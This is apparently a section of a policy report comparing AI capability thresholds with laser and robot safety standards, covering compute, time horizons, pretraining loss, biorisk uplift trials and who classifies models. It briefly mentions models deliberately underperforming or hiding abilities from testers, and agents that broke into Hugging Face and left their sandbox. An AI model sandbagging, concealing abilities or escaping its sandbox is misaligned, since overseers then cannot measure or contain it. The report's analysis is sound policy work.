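The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. The Llama model therefore falls between the two thresholds. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 and the largest training runs of 2025 at several times 10^26, so the largest runs now exceed both thresholds.

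Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as developers get more out of each operation. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A model well below California's threshold could then do what only models above it can do now. Lasers become more efficient too, but no laser can turn more than 100% of its electricity into light, so the electricity supplied always limits the energy of the beam. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how much a model can learn from each operation.

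Training compute is a poor measure of danger, because two models trained with equal compute may have learned very different things. A compute threshold is still an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely. It can be applied before the model exists to be tested, and a model cannot change the result by deliberately underperforming.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures a model's performance as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

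A model's time horizon tracks danger fairly well when the model works alone as an agent. Breaking into a company takes many steps in a row, and a model that loses track of the task after ten minutes is unlikely to finish. The horizon is less useful for dangers that come from advice, because a model with a short horizon could still give a would-be poisoner the information they lacked. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also mostly about software, so a long horizon is little evidence of skill in a biology laboratory.

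The 50% success rate can mislead in both directions. If a model has an even chance at every attempt, an attacker who can try five times has a 97% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.5^5). But a model may also succeed every time at half the tasks and never at the other half, and then repeated attempts don't help. In METR's early results, time horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%, so the measurement depends heavily on the chosen rate.

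METR is also running out of tasks. If the doubling every 3.6 months continues, 27 hours will become about 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Testers would then need many tasks of that length, and skilled people to spend weeks on each one for comparison. When a model solves every task, the result is again only a lower bound.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's candidate for a shared scale is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model, before any later training, predicts unseen text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

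Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a good predictor, and that the many other techniques mostly harness it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, from which the perplexities below follow:

| Loss on OpenAI's test text | Perplexity | OpenAI's description |
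|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | The range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

Loss can be measured more consistently than performance on a capability test, and in this respect it is the closest thing AI has to a power meter. The measurement needs no clever prompt, and anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets the same number.

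Pretraining loss has also been falling much faster lately. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The published figures cover 13 models, all scored on text from OpenAI's own code.

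People disagree about the cause of the fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, part of the fall came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of unseen text.

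The greater problem for safety is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Anthropic's chief science officer makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

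Loss and capability also diverge over longer periods. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the research group Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, dates the speedup in OpenAI's scores on that index to 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until 2026. A regulator who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress in between.

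A limit on loss could even make this worse. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that such a limit would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the wait to find better ways to train models.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this problem himself, along with an "unknown floor", meaning that nobody knows how low the loss can go. As an example of gaming the score, they describe an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would do terribly at predicting any text that contains a Z, but would be about as dangerous as a model that used the letter.

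The table above also had to be filled in after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, said that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. By contrast, a laser's power is useful for safety because people know what each level does to an eye.

### One number for uneven abilities

Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 on hacking and 10 on virology, while another scores 50 on both, so their averages are the same. If a score of 80 in either field calls for strong safeguards, only the first model needs them, but any limit on the average would apply equally to both. Real models can be at least this uneven. When METR compared fields in July 2025, the best models had time horizons of an hour or more on many programming and reasoning tests but only about two minutes when operating a computer through its screen. METR thought poor tools might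 be part of the reason, so the gap may have been partly due to elicitation.

A laser engineer could reply that watts are also a poor measure of danger. The Class 1 limit is about 0.4 mW for red light. Schulmeister reports that for infrared light between 1,350 and 1,400 nanometres, the standard allows up to 500 mW through a pupil-sized opening, more than a thousand times as much, because the front of the eye absorbs most of this light before it reaches the retina. The danger also depends on how quickly the energy is released. A laser that averages 1 mW could store its energy for a second and release it in a ten-nanosecond pulse of 100 kilowatts, which could blind someone.

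The laser rules deal with this by setting a separate limit for each wavelength and duration, then combining the results. Under the American rule, a tester who finds two wavelengths in the same range divides each emission by its own limit and adds the ratios. A beam at 60% of the limit for each wavelength fails, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is over 1. The tester checks wavelengths in different ranges separately.

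AI policy could copy much of the approach in machine safety standards. Each field of ability would have its own limit, and abilities that contribute to the same harm would count together. For example, a model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and working unsupervised may be more dangerous than one would expect from either score alone.

Adding ratios would be a crude way to combine abilities, though, because a plan can fail completely if one skill is missing. The list of fields would also be harder to complete. The American rule covers every wavelength from 180 nanometres to 1 millimetre, which leaves no gaps in that range, but an AI developer may well forget an ability or not know that it exists.

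### What would count as an upper bound

A bound stated in money and time would be enough for many decisions, even though we shouldn't expect any bound on capability to be as firm as the conservation of energy. For example, the bound might be that getting a certain model to give real help with a virus would take at least a million dollars and six months of expert work. Safes are rated in a similar way, by the number of minutes a skilled burglar with specified tools needs to get in.

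Some early evidence suggests that developers could make such a statement. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the models remained substantially resistant. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, however, so the result puts a better bound on what the model knows than on what it can help someone do.

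In a convincing test, one team would hide abilities of known strength in some of a set of models, much as airports test their scanners with dummy weapons. A second team, not knowing which models these are, would put increasing effort into testing each one and record its best score at every stage. If the scores level off, the team can use the curve to predict the score at ten times the effort, and other teams can check that prediction. The method would have to recover nearly all the hidden abilities, and its predicted ceilings would have to hold against new tools and prompting tricks for a year or more, over several generations of models. It would then be fair to say that capability can be bounded from above for a stated amount of effort. If new tricks that took little effort kept producing scores above the ceilings, or if models learned to hide an ability even from testers who retrain them,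 a low score would still mean only that nobody had yet found a way to get a higher one.

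## Whether anyone knows how much capability causes harm

Even if testers knew exactly what a model can do, someone would still have to decide how much capability is too much. Robot engineers can look up their limits in a table of forces and pressures, based largely on tests in which researchers pressed on volunteers until they felt pain.

### A hundred people in Mainz

The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study at the University of Mainz, which the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) summarizes in *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). Researchers held each of 100 people still in a test rig and pushed a 14 mm square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, three times each. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* reports that the force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the person pressed a button to signal that the pressure had begun to hurt.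 The tests produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

People differ a good deal in how much pressure they can take before it hurts, so the standards committee had to choose a percentile, and it chose the 75th. Three-quarters of the volunteers had signalled pain at or below that pressure, so most people would feel at least slight pain at the limit. A stricter committee could have chosen the 10th percentile from the same data.

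### The Fraunhofer tests

The Mainz study covered only slow pressure from a small, fairly hard object. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional. The force limits for blunt contact and for sudden knocks rested on older literature that nobody had verified.

Behrens's team at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, therefore tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019. To test slow pinching, the team used the same device as the Mainz researchers. To test knocks, it released a weighted pendulum from a little higher each time until the person said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles just before a blow.

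Doctors had the team begin with the volunteers' arms and legs. The team moved on to more delicate parts of the body only after confirming that pain began well below the forces that cause injury. The doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions, so the team estimated the neck limit by multiplying its figures for the temple by 1.2. It collected about 29,000 results, and no volunteer suffered even a slight injury.

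The table compares some of the ISO limits for a trapped body part with those the team proposed:

| Body part | ISO pressure limit (N/cm²) | Fraunhofer pressure limit (N/cm²) | ISO force limit (N) | Fraunhofer force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Jaw muscle | 110 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 50 | 140 | 80 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 50 | 110 | 60 |
| Thigh | 250 | 70 | 220 | 140 |

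The Fraunhofer team based its figures on the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 70% men. Women signalled pain earlier at some places on the body, so a factory that employs mostly women would need lower figures.

The disagreement about pressure is large. The Fraunhofer team tested eleven people in the same way as the Mainz researchers, and its 90th percentile for the abdomen was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² at Mainz. The team doubts the Mainz figure because that pressure over even one square centimetre would require a force of 335 newtons, and the Mainz researchers measured only 36. Both groups had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners, which the sensor film did not cover, and this may partly explain the difference. Eleven people is a small sample, but a separate study of 90 men produced results much closer to Fraunhofer's.

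ISO still uses its old figures, though the accident insurers expect the committees to consider the new ones at the next revision. Even for a robot pressing on someone's stomach, two competent laboratories can produce figures that differ by a factor of almost seven. But a third can repeat the test in a few weeks and find out which is right.

### Pain or injury as the limit

Researchers also disagree about whether a robot should stay below the level that causes pain or only below the level that causes injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows either criterion, depending on the collision risk at the workplace. It defines the onset of injury as swelling or a small bruise.

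The Fraunhofer team expects pain limits to make robots slow, and wonders whether the lost productivity is justified. Early studies suggest that bruising begins at about three times the force that starts to hurt. Because a robot's permitted speed rises in proportion to the permitted force, a limit based on injury would let it move about three times as fast and hit with about nine times the energy. Pain is also partly subjective, because mood and attention affect when people feel it.

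On the other hand, a worker may get bumped many times a year and can reasonably object to being hurt each time. Pain is also a convenient warning sign because it comes before the harm and researchers can produce it safely. They can bring a hundred people to the edge of pain thousands of times without harming anyone, but they can hardly bruise each of those people in 29 places. When the Fraunhofer team wrote up its results, only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people.

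### Below the dose that injures half the time

Researchers can't burn volunteers' retinas to find the harmful dose of laser light, so exposure limits for eyes come mostly from experiments on animals, especially monkeys. Researchers expose the animals' eyes to different doses and look for damage. These experiments produce an estimate called the ED50, which Stuck (2012), in *ICNIRP Exposure Limits for Laser Radiation*, defines as the dose with a 50% chance of producing a visible lesion within 1 to 48 hours.

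The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) then divides the ED50 by a reduction factor. ICNIRP (2013) uses a factor of about 10 for a beam that focuses to a tiny spot on the retina, 2 for larger sources whose spot size researchers know well, and at least about 3 for skin.

*Comparison of Retinal Thermal Injury Thresholds with Class 1 AELs* (Schulmeister and Rauter, 2025) advises that the factor should reflect how uncertain the data are. The tiny spot, for example, may have been about three times as wide in the monkeys' eyes as the smallest spot possible in a human eye. *Comments on the Application of ICNIRP Laser Exposure Limits* (Schulmeister, Sliney and Stuck, 2018) notes that a person whose eye focuses more sharply might be injured at a third of the measured dose, in which case the apparent factor of 10 would really be about 3.

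For larger sources, a factor of 2 is safer than it sounds. If a two-second exposure must heat the retina by 20 °C to injure it, half the exposure heats it by only 10 °C. Heat damage drops so steeply as temperature falls that Schulmeister and colleagues see no relevant risk at that level. They add that monkeys' eyes are, if anything, more sensitive than people's.

The 2013 revision changed some of these margins. For a visible pulse lasting a few nanoseconds, the old limit was 0.2 microjoules into the eye. A worst-case experiment on a rhesus monkey had since found an injury threshold of 0.64 microjoules, which left a margin of

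0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2.

ICNIRP cut the limit by a factor of 2.5, to 0.08 microjoules, which raised the margin to 8. British experts thought the cut unnecessary. For some larger sources, ICNIRP raised the limits because the old margins had been needlessly wide.

ICNIRP acknowledges that it has too little data to set limits for chronic exposure. But for a single flash, it knows the harmful dose, roughly how far off that figure could be, and how quickly the risk drops at lower doses.

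### The trial behind Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

The nearest AI equivalent to these experiments is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task using only the internet and others use an AI model as well. Such trials were rare in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic.

Anthropic ran its trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans:

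| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had derived two thresholds from an analysis of possible threats. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, and everyone's plan contained critical failures. But the company considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out needing stronger protections.

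The margins of error support that caution. If the true averages were at the unfavourable ends of the ranges, the ratio would be 76/12, or 6.3. At the favourable ends it would be 50/38, or 1.3. The trial therefore could not show which side of either threshold the model was on. The upper threshold was also a poor fit for the test, since a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%. (Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

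Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. The company had not determined that the model needed them, and it left open the option of removing them if further tests showed that it didn't.

### From a written plan to a laboratory

Someone with a good plan for a weapon is still far from having one. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned whether these evaluations capture the real danger. Anthropic itself calls written trials much weaker evidence than real-world attempts. Written trials leave out practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

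Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. This suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the pandemic prevention charity Sentinel Bio helped fund it, so it is almost certainly the study Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI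 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, ranging from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus, and received no instructions on how to do them. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

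Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

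Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

### Why the evidence stayed ambiguous

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners competent virologists within eight weeks, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit, which might matter a great deal to a determined group.

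Results like these left Anthropic in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", without a strong argument that the risk was either low or high.

The laboratory trial was also out of date by the time its results appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the paper came out on February 18, 2026. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software task that models can complete would have tripled between those dates. Models may not improve at the same pace in biology, but people's skill at using them changes too. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

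Robot researchers have an easier job than researchers who run uplift trials, because human pain thresholds change little from year to year. The Mainz and Fraunhofer results still apply if a robot maker doubles the power of its motors. An uplift trial measures how much a particular model helps a particular group of people, and its result may soon be out of date because both models and their users change.

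### Common pain and rare catastrophe

Pain is common and local, and researchers can produce it in a laboratory on demand. Nobody can run an experiment in which a hundred people release a virus, and there are very few past cases to learn from. Researchers can count successes on harmless substitute tasks, but they don't know how those relate to success in an attack. For robots, the corresponding relationship is the threefold gap between pain and bruising, and even that figure comes from early studies.

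How much capability causes harm also depends on what other people do. A retina burns at roughly the same dose of light everywhere, but the harm from deliberate epidemics depends on how many people try to start one, whether the police catch them, whether DNA suppliers check their orders, and how quickly a vaccine arrives. A model that would be dangerous in a country without these safeguards might add little risk in a country where they work well. A capability threshold could therefore be right when a company sets it and wrong two years later, even if the model has not changed.

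The problem is less severe for some other dangers. Criminals attack computer networks every day, and researchers can build a copy of a company's network and have people attack it with and without a model's help. A limit on hacking ability could therefore rest on much better evidence than a limit on virology ability, at least for ordinary attacks. A cyberattack that disables a country's power grid would be nearly as hard to study as an epidemic.

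### Working back from an acceptable risk

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to set capability limits without the missing experiments. A policy could first state how much risk is acceptable, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Developers could then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. Koessler and her colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are still unreliable.

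Designers of large aircraft similarly aim to limit catastrophic failures of a system to at most about one per billion flight hours. They can estimate this rate by combining the known failure rates of the parts, without having to observe a billion hours of flight.

For AI, surveys of experts have to substitute for those failure rates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even then, safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower it to 0.4%. The typical expert did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had.

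A simple formula shows how much depends on such estimates. Let b be the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by the people a model might help, without the model. If the model multiplies their chance of success by u, the added risk is b(u − 1). A policy that accepts an added risk of a therefore allows

u = 1 + a/b.

Suppose society accepts an extra 0.1 percentage points a year:

| Yearly risk without the model | Highest acceptable uplift |
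|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.3% | 1.3 times |
| 0.1% | 2 times |
| 0.03% | 4.3 times |
| 0.01% | 11 times |

The laboratory trial's central estimate of 1.4 is too high in the first two rows but acceptable in the other three. The ratio of 2.53 from Anthropic's written trial is too high in the first three. No experiment shows which row a policymaker should use. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to try.

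The same reading applies to Anthropic's thresholds. If its trial scores translated directly into chances of success, an uplift of 2.8 would add 1.8 times the original risk, and an uplift of 5 would add four times. Whether either increase is acceptable depends on how large the original risk was. Anthropic says its best estimates of how trial scores relate to real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model.

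Koessler and colleagues are right that a capability threshold should rest on a stated risk. Otherwise nobody can tell whether two people disagree about biology or about how much danger to accept. The robot committee also had to decide how much danger to accept when it picked the 75th percentile, but it had 9,000 measurements to work from. An AI policymaker who works back from an acceptable risk still needs a value for b, which is currently mostly a matter of opinion.

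### Trials that could settle more of it

More trials like the 2025 one would help only if they were much larger or measured something more common than finishing all three core tasks. With 6.6% of the internet group succeeding, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take about 1,600 in each, more than twenty times as many as in 2025. Counting the steps people complete and giving them more time, as Hong and colleagues suggest, would be more practical.

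A standing trial could deal with the problem of outdated models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British RECOVERY trial compared several treatments with usual care and added new ones as they became available. A laboratory could similarly recruit beginners all year round, keep an internet-only group going, and add each new frontier model when it is released. It would also need a group thoroughly trained in using models, since attackers may practise for longer than the four hours participants had in 2025.

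Researchers could then check whether cheaper tests predict the laboratory results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people without a science background answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people who could program did longer tasks on a computer. If scores on such tests rose with laboratory success over four or five generations of models, a regulator could set a limit on the score and know roughly how much laboratory success it corresponded to. If one rose while the other barely changed, the score would be a poor measure of the danger.

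Even a perfect laboratory trial would not give a value for b. Forecasters could estimate it better by predicting the yearly number of events that are more common than epidemics, such as DNA suppliers refusing suspicious orders or police uncovering plots, and checking their predictions against the records. Governments hold much of that information and would have to share it with the forecasters.

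## Who assigns the class and who checks it

Most machines in Europe go on sale without independent testing. The maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. AI companies also classify their own products. But a machine maker follows rules that others wrote, and the authorities can take a machine off the market if the maker assessed it wrongly.

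### When a machine needs an outside check

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal safety requirements. From January 20, 2027, machines in the EU will come under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive. Two lists in an annex determine who carries out the assessment:

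| Type of machine or component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| On neither list, such as an ordinary robot arm | The maker |
| On the longer list of 19 entries, such as chainsaws, hand-loaded metal presses and devices that detect people | The maker, if it follows a recognized standard that covers all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body |
| On the shorter list of six, such as vehicle lifts and safety components that learn | Always a notified body |

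A notified body is a testing or certification organization that a national authority has approved and continues to monitor. The maker pays its fees. The body may examine a design, audit the maker's whole quality system or check an individual machine, and it must refuse approval if the requirements are not met.

The European Commission can change the lists, based on how likely and severe the harm could be. A seriously dangerous product belongs on the shorter list if it also meets at least one of four conditions: recognized standards do not cover it, similar serious accidents keep happening, makers keep misapplying the standards, or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain because the technology is new. The regulation does not cover frontier AI models, which are not machines. If it did, they would meet the conditions about missing standards and uncertain methods.

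Regulators have most of their power after a machine is on sale. If they have good reason to think it is dangerous, they investigate and tell the maker to fix it. If the maker doesn't, regulators can ban sales or order a recall. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

*Principles for Consistent Application of the IEC Laser Product Safety Standard* (Schulmeister and Vees, 2005) explains that under the European law of the time, authorities could act before anyone had been hurt, often after a random check or a complaint from a competitor. A maker could also owe compensation for an injury even if it had followed the standard. These risks give a maker a reason to classify its product honestly even when nobody is checking.

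### NIST's test of laser pointers

American laser makers certify their own products. But when Hadler, Tobares and Dowell (2013) tested 122 laser pointers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 89.7% of the green pointers and 44.4% of the red ones exceeded the federal limit at one or more wavelengths (*Random testing reveals excessive power in commercial laser pointers*).

NIST tested laser pointers that it chose at random. All were labeled Class 3R or its older American equivalent, which allow up to 5 mW of visible light. NIST reported that about half emitted at least twice the limit at some wavelength. The strongest reached 66.5 mW, which would put it in Class 3B.

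Some of the excess was invisible infrared. A green pointer makes its light from infrared, which the housing is supposed to keep in, but more than three-quarters of the tested devices let out too much of it. People don't blink at infrared because they can't see it. Hadler told Inside Science about a 15-year-old who bought a pointer online and bounced the beam off a mirror. The reflected beam swept across the teenager's face and left permanent lesions in both retinas.

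Laser pointers are probably among the worst cases of self-classification, because they are cheap and many buyers can't check the label. Makers of industrial lasers sell to factories with trained safety staff and have more to lose from a wrong label. The NIST figures show that self-classification can fail badly in a market with little checking, but they don't give a failure rate for lasers in general.

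Checking a laser's class can be easy. NIST's test equipment cost about $2,000, used off-the-shelf parts and measured power to within 5%. NIST is not a regulator, so it passed its data to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody can check an AI model's class as easily, because bug bounties and laboratory trials take many people weeks of work. Fewer outsiders can therefore catch an AI company's mistake, which makes self-classification riskier for AI than for lasers.

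Schulmeister and Vees also met laser makers who tried to "bend the rules". For example, some argued that a classification test could assume users would follow the manual, although the standard was intended to require tests of every technically possible configuration. An AI company would be making the same argument if it put a model in a low-risk class because its terms of use forbid dangerous requests.

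### Safety functions that learn

Two of the six categories that always need a notified body involve machine learning. They cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. An example would be a robot whose camera system learns to recognize people and slows the arm when they come close. The notified body has to assess only the learning system, and the maker can assess the rest of the robot as usual.

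The European Union sets several requirements for the control systems of machines that learn or act with some autonomy:

- The maker's risk assessment fixes the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and the space it is meant to move in.
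- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- The software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five.
- The system must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, where the risks call for it.

The risk assessment must also cover the ways in which the maker expects the machine's behavior to change after sale.

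These requirements would suit AI agents well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far outside their defined task, and some of them left the space OpenAI had given them. A robot engineer can enforce a limit on space with a mechanical stop that works whatever the robot has learned, but an AI developer has to rely on a sandbox, which is itself software.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour", so the term's scope is unclear. A camera system that finishes its training at the factory and never changes again is arguably not evolving, although its mistakes may be just as hard to predict. Most AI models also have fixed weights once they are released. The camera system's maker might still need a notified body, because devices that detect people are on the longer list. Makers of devices on that list can assess their own products only if a recognized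 standard covers everything relevant.

No such standard for AI exists yet under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks across Europe. A machine with an AI safety function could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP explains that this changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap by moving the technical requirements for such AI into the Machinery Regulation.

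*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by August 2, 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on recognized standards under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will still apply from January 2027, so for about 18 months manufacturers will work under its general rules for learning systems without the more detailed ones. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

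### Who classifies AI models now

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the decision but usually do not have to approve it.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticize the company as long as they protect confidential information.

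These are good rules for independence, but the reviewer cannot stop a release. Anthropic admits that no established organizations or procedures exist for this work, which it calls an experiment. It also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

In the White House Accord of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more outside checking. The agreement had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent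 committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins. But the companies could hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and they will set those standards themselves. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

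California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents to the state. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

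The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes the training compute threshold, and the Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on its own initiative. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. But developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. The Act exempts much research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission can inspect a model that a company uses only internally.

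| Arrangement | Who classifies the model | What outsiders can do | What happens if the company is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Review some risk reports and publish comments | Public criticism, and possibly pressure from the board or the trust |
| White House Accord | The company | Monitor model safety as the company's hired auditor | No set penalty |
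| California's SB 53 | The company, under a framework it publishes | Receive incident reports and verify claims, as state officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
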